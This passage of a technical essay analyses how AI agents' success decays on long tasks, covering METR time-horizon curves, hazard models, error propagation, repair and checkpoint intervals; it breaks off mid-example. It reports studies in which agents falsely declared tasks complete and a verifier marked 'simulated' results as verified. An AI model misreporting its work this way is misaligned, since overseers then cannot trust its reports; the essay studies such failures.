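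Results from ordinary work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates put the 50% horizon at around three hours or less. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay that draws on internal data from OpenAI and Google, argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research and that the gap is growing.

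OpenAI's figures can also be used for a rough test of the squaring rule on work outside METR's set. Squaring 46% gives 21% for tasks twice as long, well below the actual 35%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, and squaring the first gives 5%. Both pairs suggest that the hazard falls with task length, with *k* between 0.4 and 0.5. But a different mix of work in the shorter and longer groups could also produce this pattern, since agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

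### What the tasks leave out

A program scores every task in METR's original set, so the set excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgement. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when someone assesses their work as a whole. Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks for "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

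No task in the original set requires an agent to deal with another agent, which is the most important omission for chains of workers. The curves therefore describe a single agent that starts from clear instructions, with no handoffs like the one that spoiled the refund program.

Very few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, either. An agent can often run its code, see that it fails and try again before submitting.

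## What decay curves show about the cause

A hazard that seems to fall with task length may mean that an agent becomes more dependable as it works, or only that the long tasks it completes are easy. Hamilton (2026) and Ord both interpret the curves the first way, though Hamilton warned that METR's data barely separate a task's length from its difficulty. The difference matters for chains because dividing a task among fresh workers loses any dependability that a single worker would have gained by continuing, which is none if its hazard is constant.

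### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks at every length. An agent has a constant 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a constant 50% chance for each hour of a hard one.

| Task length | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | All tasks completed | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
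| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 11% |

The last column shows the percentage drop in the overall success rate compared with tasks one hour shorter. The drop shrinks from 30% towards 10%, although the agent never improves, because hard tasks make up less and less of the successes. At eight hours, 99% of the completed tasks are easy. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and eight-hour averages has a shape parameter of 0.70, within the range Hamilton found for leading models.

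Demographers know this effect well. In 1979 James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard analysed how differences in individual *frailty* affect a population's death rates. Vaupel and Yashin explain in *Heterogeneity's ruses* (1985) that as a group of people, animals or machines ages, those at highest risk tend to die or drop out first, so the pattern for the group can differ surprisingly from the pattern for any individual. They warn that a policy based on the group's pattern may be wrong if its effect depends on how individuals respond. In *The Deviant Dynamics*, they add that individual death rates rise faster than the group's observed rate.

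Each METR task has only one length, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones, whereas demographers can follow the same people for decades. Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human time, and that averaging them would make the hazard appear to decline even if it were constant in every task.

### How much tasks of the same length differ

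Tasks of the same length seem to vary widely in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated this variation with item-response theory, a method from educational testing for inferring each examinee's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for the models as an average task 4.7 times longer. At two standard deviations, the factor was more than 20.

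Moss concluded that METR overstated 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten, because very hard tasks pull down the average success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his model gave 0.8 minutes, while METR's gave 15. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's curve already averages over all tasks of a given length, and Moss withdrew his claim that it describes only typical tasks. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the spread in Moss's model included errors in the human times, since for some tasks METR had only estimated them.

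In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry examined those errors. By his analysis, 80% of individual human attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. Such errors put tasks of different true lengths at the same point on the axis, which flattens the curve much as mixing tasks of different difficulty does.

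Occasional failures on trivial tasks also flatten the fitted curve. When Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve became steeper. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. He also tested several curves on tasks left out of the fitting. The Weibull and most of the logistic versions did about equally well, and the best was a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models. Differences in shape between individual models may therefore be mostly noise.

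All these analyses assume that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) instead estimates this relationship from the data and finds that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If this were a survival curve, it would mean that agents almost stop failing after two minutes and start again after thirty. Something unusual about METR's selection of tasks seems a likelier explanation.

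Nguyen and Fithian also measured how often repeated runs of a task agree. If each run succeeded independently with the probability the fitted curve gives for the task's length, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so a model's success evidently depends on much more than the task's length.

### One curve from many kinds of hazard

In a preprint from November 2026, Zhao uses this agreement between runs to study what happens within a task. The model gives every task its own difficulty *Z*, which plays the part of frailty. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is

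*p* = exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*).

The difficulties vary from task to task, but their distribution is the same at every length. Here *k* describes a single task, whereas Hamilton's *k* described the average over many tasks. A *k* below 1 still means that the hazard falls, and a *k* above 1 means that it rises.

Zhao proves that a log-logistic success curve with slope *β* can come from any *k* equal to or greater than *β*. A curve with a *β* of 0.8, for example, fits a *k* of 0.8, 1 or 2 equally well. More data of the same kind would not help, because the three curves are identical. A higher *k* needs a wider spread of difficulty, so that hard tasks drop out fast enough to hide the rising hazard in the rest. The curve shows the direction of the hazard only when *β* is above 1, which requires a rising hazard. The same lower bound on *k* holds for a Weibull curve and its fitted shape, so a fitted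 shape of 0.6 rules out only values of *k* below 0.6.

These possibilities have very different consequences for a chain. The earlier estimate that ten fresh copies of GPT-5 would complete a 137-minute task about 24% of the time, based on a log-logistic curve with a *β* of 0.81, treated the pieces as unrelated tasks. Suppose instead that all ten pieces share the difficulty of the original task, and that each new worker starts again at the beginning of the hazard curve. Division then multiplies the total hazard of every task by 10^(1−*k*), and the chain's success rate is

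1 / (1 + 10^(*β*(1−*k*)/*k*)).

This gives a success rate of 39% if *k* is 0.81, 50% if it is 1, and 72% if it is 2. A single agent doing the whole task succeeds 50% of the time in each case. Dividing the task can therefore lower the success rate, leave it unchanged or raise it considerably, and a developer cannot tell from the success curve which to expect.

### Running the same task twice

Running each task more than once helps show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. It may have an even chance on each, or it may always complete half of them and never the others. One run per task cannot distinguish these cases. With two runs per task, the agent succeeds both times on about a quarter of the tasks in the first case and on half of them in the second.

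In Zhao's model, if the runs are independent, the chance of succeeding twice on a given task is

*p*² = exp(−2*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*) = exp(−*Z*(2^(1/*k*)*t*/*s*)^*k*).

The right-hand side is the chance of succeeding once on a task of the same difficulty but 2^(1/*k*) times as long. This is true for every value of *Z*, so it is true for the average over all tasks. If *S*(*t*) is the single-run curve, the pass-twice curve is *S*(2^(1/*k*)*t*). On a log₂ axis, where each unit is a doubling of length, the two curves have the same shape and lie 1/*k* units apart.

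With a *k* of 1, passing a one-hour task twice is exactly as likely as passing a two-hour task once. In the table of easy and hard tasks, the agent succeeds twice at one hour on 81% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, or 53% overall, which matches its single-run rate at two hours. Had all the tasks been equally difficult, it would have succeeded twice on 49% (70% of 70%), a rate the single-run curve reaches only at about 2 hours and 20 minutes. The shift would then have been more than one doubling of task length, which is the sign of a hazard that falls as a task goes on.

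If *k* is 2, passing two one-hour tasks is as likely as passing one 85-minute task. Two one-hour tasks are then easier to pass than one two-hour task, because the risk of failure is higher in the second hour of a long task than in the first.

Zhao also proves a version that does not assume the Weibull form. If the average hazard within a task never rises with length, the shift is at least one doubling everywhere. A confidence interval for the shift that lies entirely below one doubling is therefore evidence against both constant and falling hazards.

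### METR's runs reanalysed

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public releases of individual runs, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. The releases share 155 tasks and some runs, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. Zhao concentrated on models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, five in the first release and ten in the second.

Runs that start together may agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a server fault, which would make *k* look too high. One version of the analysis therefore uses only pairs of runs from different batches. Runs count as one batch unless a gap of more than an hour separates their start times. Another version uses only tasks for which METR measured how long people took. The table counts the leading models whose 95% interval for 1/*k* lies entirely below one, a sign of a rising hazard.

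| Runs and tasks used | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The main analyses cover more than 600 combinations of model and method, and none of their intervals lies entirely above one. As Zhao notes, the analyses did not detect a falling hazard, but one may still exist. The result does remove the support that the success curves seemed to give to Ord's and Hamilton's reading.

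For GPT-5 in the second release, the estimate of 1/*k* from pairs in different batches was 0.45, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.82. At 0.45, passing a one-hour task twice is about as likely as passing an 82-minute task once. Under a constant hazard, the single task would be 120 minutes long. A preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, reports a similar result. In METR's data, the horizon at which four runs all succeed was on average about 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon, compared with four times shorter under a constant hazard.

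The bottom row of the table is the main reason for caution. Restricting the second release to measured times removes every significant result. Restricting it to estimated times does the same, with none of six models having an interval below one. Zhao lists two possible causes, a different mix of tasks and errors in the human times, but has not confirmed either. A loss of long tasks may also contribute. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, so the set restricted to measured times has few tasks at the lengths where the best models usually fail.

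The slope of the success curve also changed between the releases. For GPT-5, Zhao's fit gives a *β* of 1.11 in the first release, which by itself would require a rising hazard. In the second, *β* is 0.79, which is compatible with all three kinds of hazard.

### Assumptions behind the result

The method requires that runs of the same task be independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. Using separate batches removes correlation within a batch but not correlation between batches, which could come from a flaw in the agent software that affects some runs in every batch. Zhao calculates that a leftover correlation of between 0.26 and 0.77, depending on the model, would be enough to move the estimate to a constant hazard. A direct test found no extra correlation within batches, but it would usually miss a correlation of 0.1.

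The comparison also requires the distribution of difficulty to be the same at every task length. If METR's long tasks are mainly research problems and its short ones mainly questions of fact, the comparison may be off in either direction. Random errors in the human times would tend to hide a rising hazard, which would make Zhao's estimates conservative.

The estimator also assumes a log-logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian's results partly support. They found that this curve fitted badly mainly for models of the GPT-4 era, and that it nearly matched their own curves for the strongest models.

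Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint. Zhao reports using AI assistants for much of the derivation, coding and drafting, and personally checking the proofs and results. Anyone can verify the shift formula in a few lines. The estimates from METR's runs are less secure until someone else repeats them, especially because Zhao did not correct for the large number of intervals.

### Two readings of a rising hazard

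Even if *k* is above 1, it describes what happens during a task only if a task that takes a person one hour behaves like the first hour of a longer task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. Under that assumption, a *k* above 1 means that an agent becomes more likely to fail as it goes on, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. Replacing the agent with a fresh one at a good checkpoint should then help.

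Without the assumption, a high *k* means only that tasks become harder for the agent faster than they become longer for people. A person might need one hour to fix a bug in one file and eight hours to find a bug caused by the interaction of ten files. An agent may fail the second task because of that interaction, which is present from the start. Fresh workers would help only if someone could divide the problem into easier parts, and whoever divides it may have to find the interaction first.

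METR's data cannot distinguish these readings, because no task appears at two lengths. To distinguish them, Zhao proposes taking a long task, making versions that stop after one hour, two hours and so on, and running each version many times with the same agent. Comparing versions of the same task avoids mixing easy tasks with hard ones. If an agent completes the one-hour version 80% of the time, it should complete the two-hour version 64% of the time under a constant hazard, 71% with a *k* of 0.6, and 41% with a *k* of 2.

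A low success rate at two hours could still mean that the second hour of work is inherently harder. To check, the experimenter could give a fresh agent a correct solution to the first hour and ask it to do only the second. If it succeeds much more often than agents that did the first hour themselves and got it right, something about the long session is causing the failures. Zhao also suggests inserting errors deliberately, to see whether agents recover from them or make further mistakes as a result. METR's usual eight runs would be too few for a single task, because at a true success rate of 64% the standard error would be 17 percentage points. Reducing that to five would take about a hundred runs of each version, or a large number of tasks divided in the same way.

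## How errors spread, worsen or get repaired within a run

A mistake made during a run can stay the same size, lead to more mistakes or get corrected. Suppose a model keeps a running total of a shop's invoices and enters $75 instead of $57. If it adds every later invoice correctly, the total stays $18 too high. The wrong entry may instead make further wrong entries more likely, so that the total gets further from the correct figure. Or the model may compare the total with a bank statement, find the difference and correct it. In METR's data, the first two outcomes count as failures and the third as a success, so the success rates are of little use for estimating how often each one happens.

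### A model with repair

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, add repair to the product rule. Suppose a share *m* of runs is in a wrong state before a step. During the step, every run makes a new error with probability *g*, and a run that was already wrong gets repaired with probability *r*. A run is wrong after the step if it has just made an error, or if it made none but carried in an old one that escaped repair. The new share is therefore

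*m*′ = *g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *r*)*m*.

The share stops changing when *m*′ equals *m*. Collecting the terms in *m* gives *m*(1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − *r*)) = *g*, and multiplying out the brackets gives

*m* = *g* / (*g* + *r* − *gr*).

With a *g* of 0.01 and an *r* of 0.2, the long-run share of wrong runs is 0.01/0.208, or 4.8%. The distance to that level is multiplied by 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 at every step, so a chain that starts clean gets 90% of the way there in ten steps. After that, the share hardly changes, whether the chain has 500 steps or 5,000. Without repair, only 0.7% of chains are still clean after 500 steps. Miranda's two-state formula gives almost the same result as Anand and Singh's. The only difference is that a step in Miranda's model cannot both repair an old error and make a new one.

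Halving the rate of new errors has about the same effect here as doubling the rate of repair. Either change lowers the 4.8% to 2.5%. Perfect repair still leaves 1% of runs wrong, because nothing comes after the last step to catch its errors.

The model assumes that every error is equally easy to repair. If one error in ten is undetectable, such errors occur at a rate of only 0.1% per step, but they accumulate, and after 500 steps 39% of runs contain at least one. The success rate then decays exponentially again, though ten times more slowly than without repair. A high average repair rate is therefore not enough for a very long chain if some errors always escape detection.

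Anand and Singh tested their formulas only against simulations of the same model, and say the simulations are not evidence about deployed systems. Realistic values of *g* and *r* have to come from experiments with language models.

### An error that stays

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, planted a single error in each of 20 long runs. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, processed a ledger that arrived one record per message, and had to begin each answer with the number of records so far. In 8,000 undisturbed steps it never got this number wrong. About 100 steps into each run, Serval altered one answer in the model's history to make the count 10 too high. The model kept adding one to the altered count, so in every run it was still exactly 10 too high about 16 to 20 steps later.

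When every later message included the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. In the repair model, *r* was zero without outside information and close to one with it, although the program supplying the count always had the correct value.

Errors of this kind can also arise without anyone planting them. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, but simple additions within a record suffered much less. The count suffered more because each answer depends on the previous one, so one error affects every later count.

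### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues used a running-sum task to test whether mistakes cause further mistakes. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn, it is given one word and has to look up the word's number, add it to the total and state the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

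Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) were told to do the task without writing out any working. All but the smallest model of each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did only one of these, but they had difficulty doing both while keeping track of the total.

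A model's own mistakes cannot explain this fall, because its history contains no mistakes until it makes the first one. To see what happens after that, Sinha and colleagues measured how often the model updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong. This accuracy also declined during a run, which could be due to the growing length of the conversation or to the mistakes in it.

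To separate the two causes, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from length. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the mistakes. They found both effects and called the effect of earlier mistakes *self-conditioning*.

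Larger models overcame the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100, but they still got worse as the share of planted errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

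Thinking models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or the software may have helped by deleting each turn's working before the next turn. Asking ordinary models to write out their working did not remove the effect.

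Showing the model only its most recent turns also improved accuracy considerably. A chain does something similar when it gives each step to a fresh worker. Showing only recent turns works here because the last total contains everything the next turn needs, though a wrong total is still passed on. Telling the model to recheck its total at every turn helped less. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their limited context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

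The effect is harder to isolate outside such a controlled task. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs on three benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% on online shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks. They acknowledge that the correctness of a step is subjective in such runs. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, examined more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models and found that planning errors and forgotten information dominated the failures as tasks got longer. They list accumulated earlier errors as a separate category, but one run can belong to several categories.

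A model's confidence in an answer may offer little protection against earlier errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared success rates on the same problems with and without earlier wrong answers in the conversation, using 50 attempts per problem. For GPT-4.1, the success rate without earlier wrong answers hardly predicted the rate after two of them (rank correlation 0.13). The correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the effect varies a good deal between models.

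In the same study, GPT-5 completed roughly 2,100 additions in a single answer. At the same success rate, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written working, none of the large models in the test managed more than six. These figures date from 2025, and current models would probably do far better, because the time horizons METR measures have grown several times longer since then.

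### When the error is also in the world

Removing old mistakes from the conversation helps in the running-sum task because the mistakes exist only there. If an agent books the wrong venue, the error is in both its history and the booking system, and editing the history doesn't change the booking.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested the consequences on tasks such as filling in a weekly plan. The researchers took 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, restored the exact state of each, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there with four versions of the history. They scored the share of the next few unfinished entries that were right at the end. These entries usually included the wrong one.

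| History given to the model | Entries right at the end |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 50% |
| With an added note that contains no information | 51% |
| With an added note that names the error and the correct value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The rewritten history contained the right answer, and the models still did worse than with no edit. They may have treated the entry as finished and not checked it again. That cannot explain most of the loss, which fell on other entries and for which Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation. The comparison also mixes the effect of honesty with that of the source, because the truthful note came from the user and the false entry appeared to be the agent's own action. A note that pointed out the wrong value without giving the right one had no clear effect.

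In a second experiment, the researchers independently varied whether an agent's database change was present and whether the agent's history contained a success or failure message. When the change was missing, a success message lowered the task completion rate from 45% to 28%. When the change was present, a success message raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

False success messages also occur outside the laboratory. The 319 states came from a set of 1,350 runs, and the agent declared the task done in 1,074 of them. In 393 of those 1,074, the plan contained a wrong value that the agent's history recorded as successfully entered. A summary written from such a history would pass the error to the next worker as completed work.

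### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues, who reported the renamed chat user example discussed earlier, studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions and programming tasks. For each run, they identified the earliest fault that led to the failure and traced it to the end.

The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. The most common kinds were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%). The median distance from the fault to the visible failure was 67% of the run, so much of the later work may have built on the fault.

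In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), the evidence reached an agent, but no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 cases an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

The agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, mostly by making a new plan or trying again, but no response removed the wrong state. A typical new plan changed the next action but was still based on the belief that had caused the problem. Rolling the agent's own state back to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so rollback alone would not have kept the agent from repeating it.

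A language model, Anthropic's Claude, did all the annotation behind these numbers, and no person has checked a sample of it. Wang and colleagues did compare its results with existing human labels for 88 of the runs. People had marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, and the origin Claude chose was within one step of it in 59% of cases. The step people marked need not be the origin, so a mismatch is not always a mistake, but Claude could still have made many mistakes.

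The other, more serious qualification is that the sample contains only failed runs, and the method traces only a fault that led to failure. An error that an agent noticed and fixed in time could not appear as the main fault of any run. This selection nearly guarantees the finding that no response removed the wrong state, so the finding can't show how often repair works in general. Even these failed runs contained some repairs. In 11 of them, Claude placed the fault later than people had, and in most of those the agents had corrected the error that people marked, then failed because of another.

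Successful runs, however, can include failures that the agent repairs. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) studied agents that work through a computer's command line. One version solved 111 tasks. In 82 of them, the failure that the researchers were watching for appeared, and the agent diagnosed it and recovered. The failure never appeared in the other 29. The command line makes recovery easier because a program that fails to run usually produces an error message, whereas an invented fact in a research report produces none.

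### Self-correction without outside feedback

Models are much worse at finding their own mistakes without an outside hint. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) cites 2024 work by Huang and colleagues that documented such failures in reasoning tasks. Chen and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that a model that reviews its reasoning using only its own judgement does not reliably improve it and may make it worse.

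In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured error detection and correction separately. Three older models each attempted 500 of the harder problems in a set of school mathematics questions. Li then asked each model whether its wrong solutions were correct and, in a separate test, told it to check them and fix any errors.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
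| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% |

Recognising an error and correcting it were evidently different skills. Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it recognised, probably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer even if the error goes unnoticed. Li observed that the most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors, and suggested that better models make fewer but deeper mistakes. Chen and colleagues point out that self-correction could then get worse as models improve. The evidence for this is thin because, with only 30 errors, DeepSeek's true correction rate could be anywhere from 6 to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both other models.

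Li tested only wrong solutions, so the results don't show how often checking turns right solutions into wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected 5 solutions and had 470 right ones. If a general instruction to recheck led it to spoil more than 1.1% of those, it would end up with fewer right answers than before. GPT-3.5 corrected 45 and had 332 right ones, so it could spoil up to 13.6% before its total fell. Self-checks therefore need a lower rate of false rejects when the worker is already more accurate.

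Training can improve models' ability to correct themselves. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* describes two methods, SCoRe and S²R, that do this with reinforcement learning. The results for thinking models in the running-sum task also suggest that the poor figures for older models are not a permanent limit.

### Do long runs end either well or badly?

Chen and colleagues claim that long runs tend to end either well or in catastrophic derailment, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which. Their main evidence is Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and then entered a loop from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the model's context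 filling up.

If errors make later errors more likely, an effect called self-conditioning, bad runs get much worse but the share of runs with no errors stays the same. Suppose the error rate starts at 1% per step and rises by one percentage point with every error. After 200 steps, 13% of runs have no errors, the same as at a steady 1%. But the average number of errors is 6.3 instead of 2, and nearly a quarter of runs have ten or more, compared with fewer than one in 20,000 at the steady rate. This makes no difference for a task in which any error is fatal, but it matters a great deal if someone has to repair the result.

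In this example, many runs fall between good and bad, with a long tail of bad ones, rather than forming two separate groups. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, measuring how far their tool calls overlapped with a standard solution. It also found a gradual process, in which the runs drifted apart over time and one unusual tool call made another more likely. But the average difference in overlap was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a run's distance from the standard solution is a weak sign of whether it will fail.

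Vending-Bench shows that results vary widely and that some runs collapse. But to show that runs fall into two groups, we would need results from many runs of the same task, with few of those results in the middle. If runs collapse suddenly, a check soon after the collapse would save most of the remaining work. If they worsen gradually, an early check may find nothing wrong enough to reject.

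## Retries, rollback and the interval between checks

If every checkpoint has a perfect verifier, with no false accepts or false rejects, a chain with unlimited retries will always deliver a correct result. The open question is how much work this takes.

Suppose a chain has *n* steps with an error rate *e*, and one attempt at a step is one unit of work. The chain checks its work every *k* steps, and each check takes *c* units. If the verifier rejects a segment, the chain rolls back to the previous checkpoint and repeats all *k* steps.

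One attempt at a segment costs *k* + *c* units. It succeeds only if all *k* steps are right, which has probability (1 − *e*)ᵏ. When independent attempts each succeed with probability *q*, it takes 1/*q* attempts on average to get a success, so a segment needs 1/(1 − *e*)ᵏ attempts. There are *n*/*k* segments, and the expected total cost is

(*n*/*k*) × (*k* + *c*) × (1 − *e*)⁻ᵏ.

For a chain of 1,000 steps, with a 1% error rate and checks that cost as much as four steps, this gives:

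| Steps between checks | Attempts per segment | Total cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 5,050 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1,890 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1,550 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1,470 |
| 40 | 1.49 | 1,640 |
| 100 | 2.73 | 2,840 |
| 1,000 (only at the end) | 23,164 | 23 million |

With a fixed interval, the total work is proportional to the chain's length, *n*. If the only check is at the end, *k* equals *n* and the work grows exponentially with length. For a chain of 2,000 steps, checking every 20 steps takes about 2,930 units of work, while checking only at the end takes about a trillion.

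### The best interval

The cost per step is (1 + *c*/*k*) × (1 − *e*)⁻ᵏ. When *ke* is small, (1 − *e*)⁻ᵏ is roughly 1 + *ke*, and the cost per step is roughly

1 + *c*/*k* + *ek*,

leaving out a small constant, *ce*. The term *c*/*k* is the cost of checking, which falls as checks become rarer. The term *ek* is the cost of redoing rejected work, which rises. Their product is always *ce*, and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting *c*/*k* = *ek* gives

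*k* = √(*c*/*e*).

In the example this is √(4/0.01) = 20 steps. The exact minimum is at

*k* = ½(√(*c*² + 4*c*/*β*) − *c*), where *β* = −ln(1 − *e*),

which comes to 18 steps and saves about two units out of 1,467. The cost changes little near the minimum. An interval of half or twice the recommended 20 steps adds only 6 or 12%, so a developer can work with a rough estimate of the error rate.

Because the best interval between checks varies with the inverse square root of the error rate, workers that make a tenth as many errors need checks only about a third as often. At an error rate of 0.1%, the best interval is 63 steps and the total cost is about 1,130 units.

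The rule depends on each check taking a fixed amount of time, like a test suite that runs for the same time however much code has changed. A reviewer who reads every line reads the same number of lines whether the work arrives in one batch or in twenty. Waiting then saves no review time and makes rollbacks longer, so it is best to check every step. Many checks take a fixed amount of time plus some time for each step they cover. If the fixed part is four units and each step adds half a unit, the best interval is about 15 steps.

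### Saving the state of long computer jobs

Operators of large computers have used a similar rule for fifty years. John Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) considered a long job on a machine that sometimes crashes. The machine periodically saves the job's state, and after a crash it resumes from the last save. If a save takes time *C* and the mean time between failures is *μ*, the best interval is about

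√(2*Cμ*).

John Daly later refined the formula to include the time a restart takes. Benoit's lecture slides, *Fault tolerance (2)*, give the example of a supercomputer that takes 20 minutes to save and fails once a day. By Young's formula, it should save every four hours, and it loses 17% of its time to saves and repeated work. If it fails ten times as often, it loses 53%. If it fails a hundred times as often, the job makes no progress, because failures come every 14 minutes and a save takes longer than that.

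The mean number of steps between errors is 1/*e*, so Young's rule would place checks √(2*c*/*e*) steps apart, or 28 steps in the example instead of 20. The factor of two appears because Young's rule is for faults that are noticed immediately. A crash stops the machine at once and is equally likely at any point in the interval, so it destroys half an interval of work on average. The expected rework is then *ek*/2 per step, and setting this equal to *c*/*k* gives Young's rule. After a wrong result, the chain continues to the next check and then has to redo the whole interval. Using 28 steps by mistake would increase the work in the example by only 3%.

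Supercomputers can also produce wrong results without crashing, for instance when a stray error flips bits in memory. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) studied these silent errors in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*. A machine that saves its state without checking it may save the error too, so it would have to keep several old saves in the hope that one is good. They therefore verify the state immediately before a save, which guarantees that this save is correct.

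When saving takes less effort than checking, their scheme makes several saves for each check. Most AI chains fit this case because they can copy a folder of files with almost no effort. After a failed check, a chain could test the saves made since the previous check and keep the steps before the error. This would not be worthwhile in the example, because finding the first bad state among 20 by repeated halving takes four or five checks, or about 17 units, and rescues only about ten steps. It would be worthwhile if a check took only one unit.

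### Retries without a correctness signal

A developer without a verifier can still repeat each step and keep the most common answer, which is a form of voting. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the resources used by voting and by verified retries. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and checks.

With a perfect verifier that checks every step, the expected cost is *n*(1 + *c*)/(1 − *e*), the formula above with *k* = 1. Without one, the chain has to make an error unlikely at all *n* steps together. To keep the total risk of failure below *δ*, each step can have a risk of only about *δ*/*n*, so longer chains need more samples at every step. The number also depends on the margin *γ*, the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. Zhao and colleagues prove that for some tasks with two possible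 answers at each step, any method that settles each step by sampling alone needs at least

(*n*/4*γ*²) × ln(*n*/8*δ*)

model calls on average. The bound covers methods that decide as they go how many samples to draw. It doesn't cover methods that use later steps to correct earlier ones.

Take 1,000 steps, a 10% risk of failure, and a verifier that costs as much as one step:

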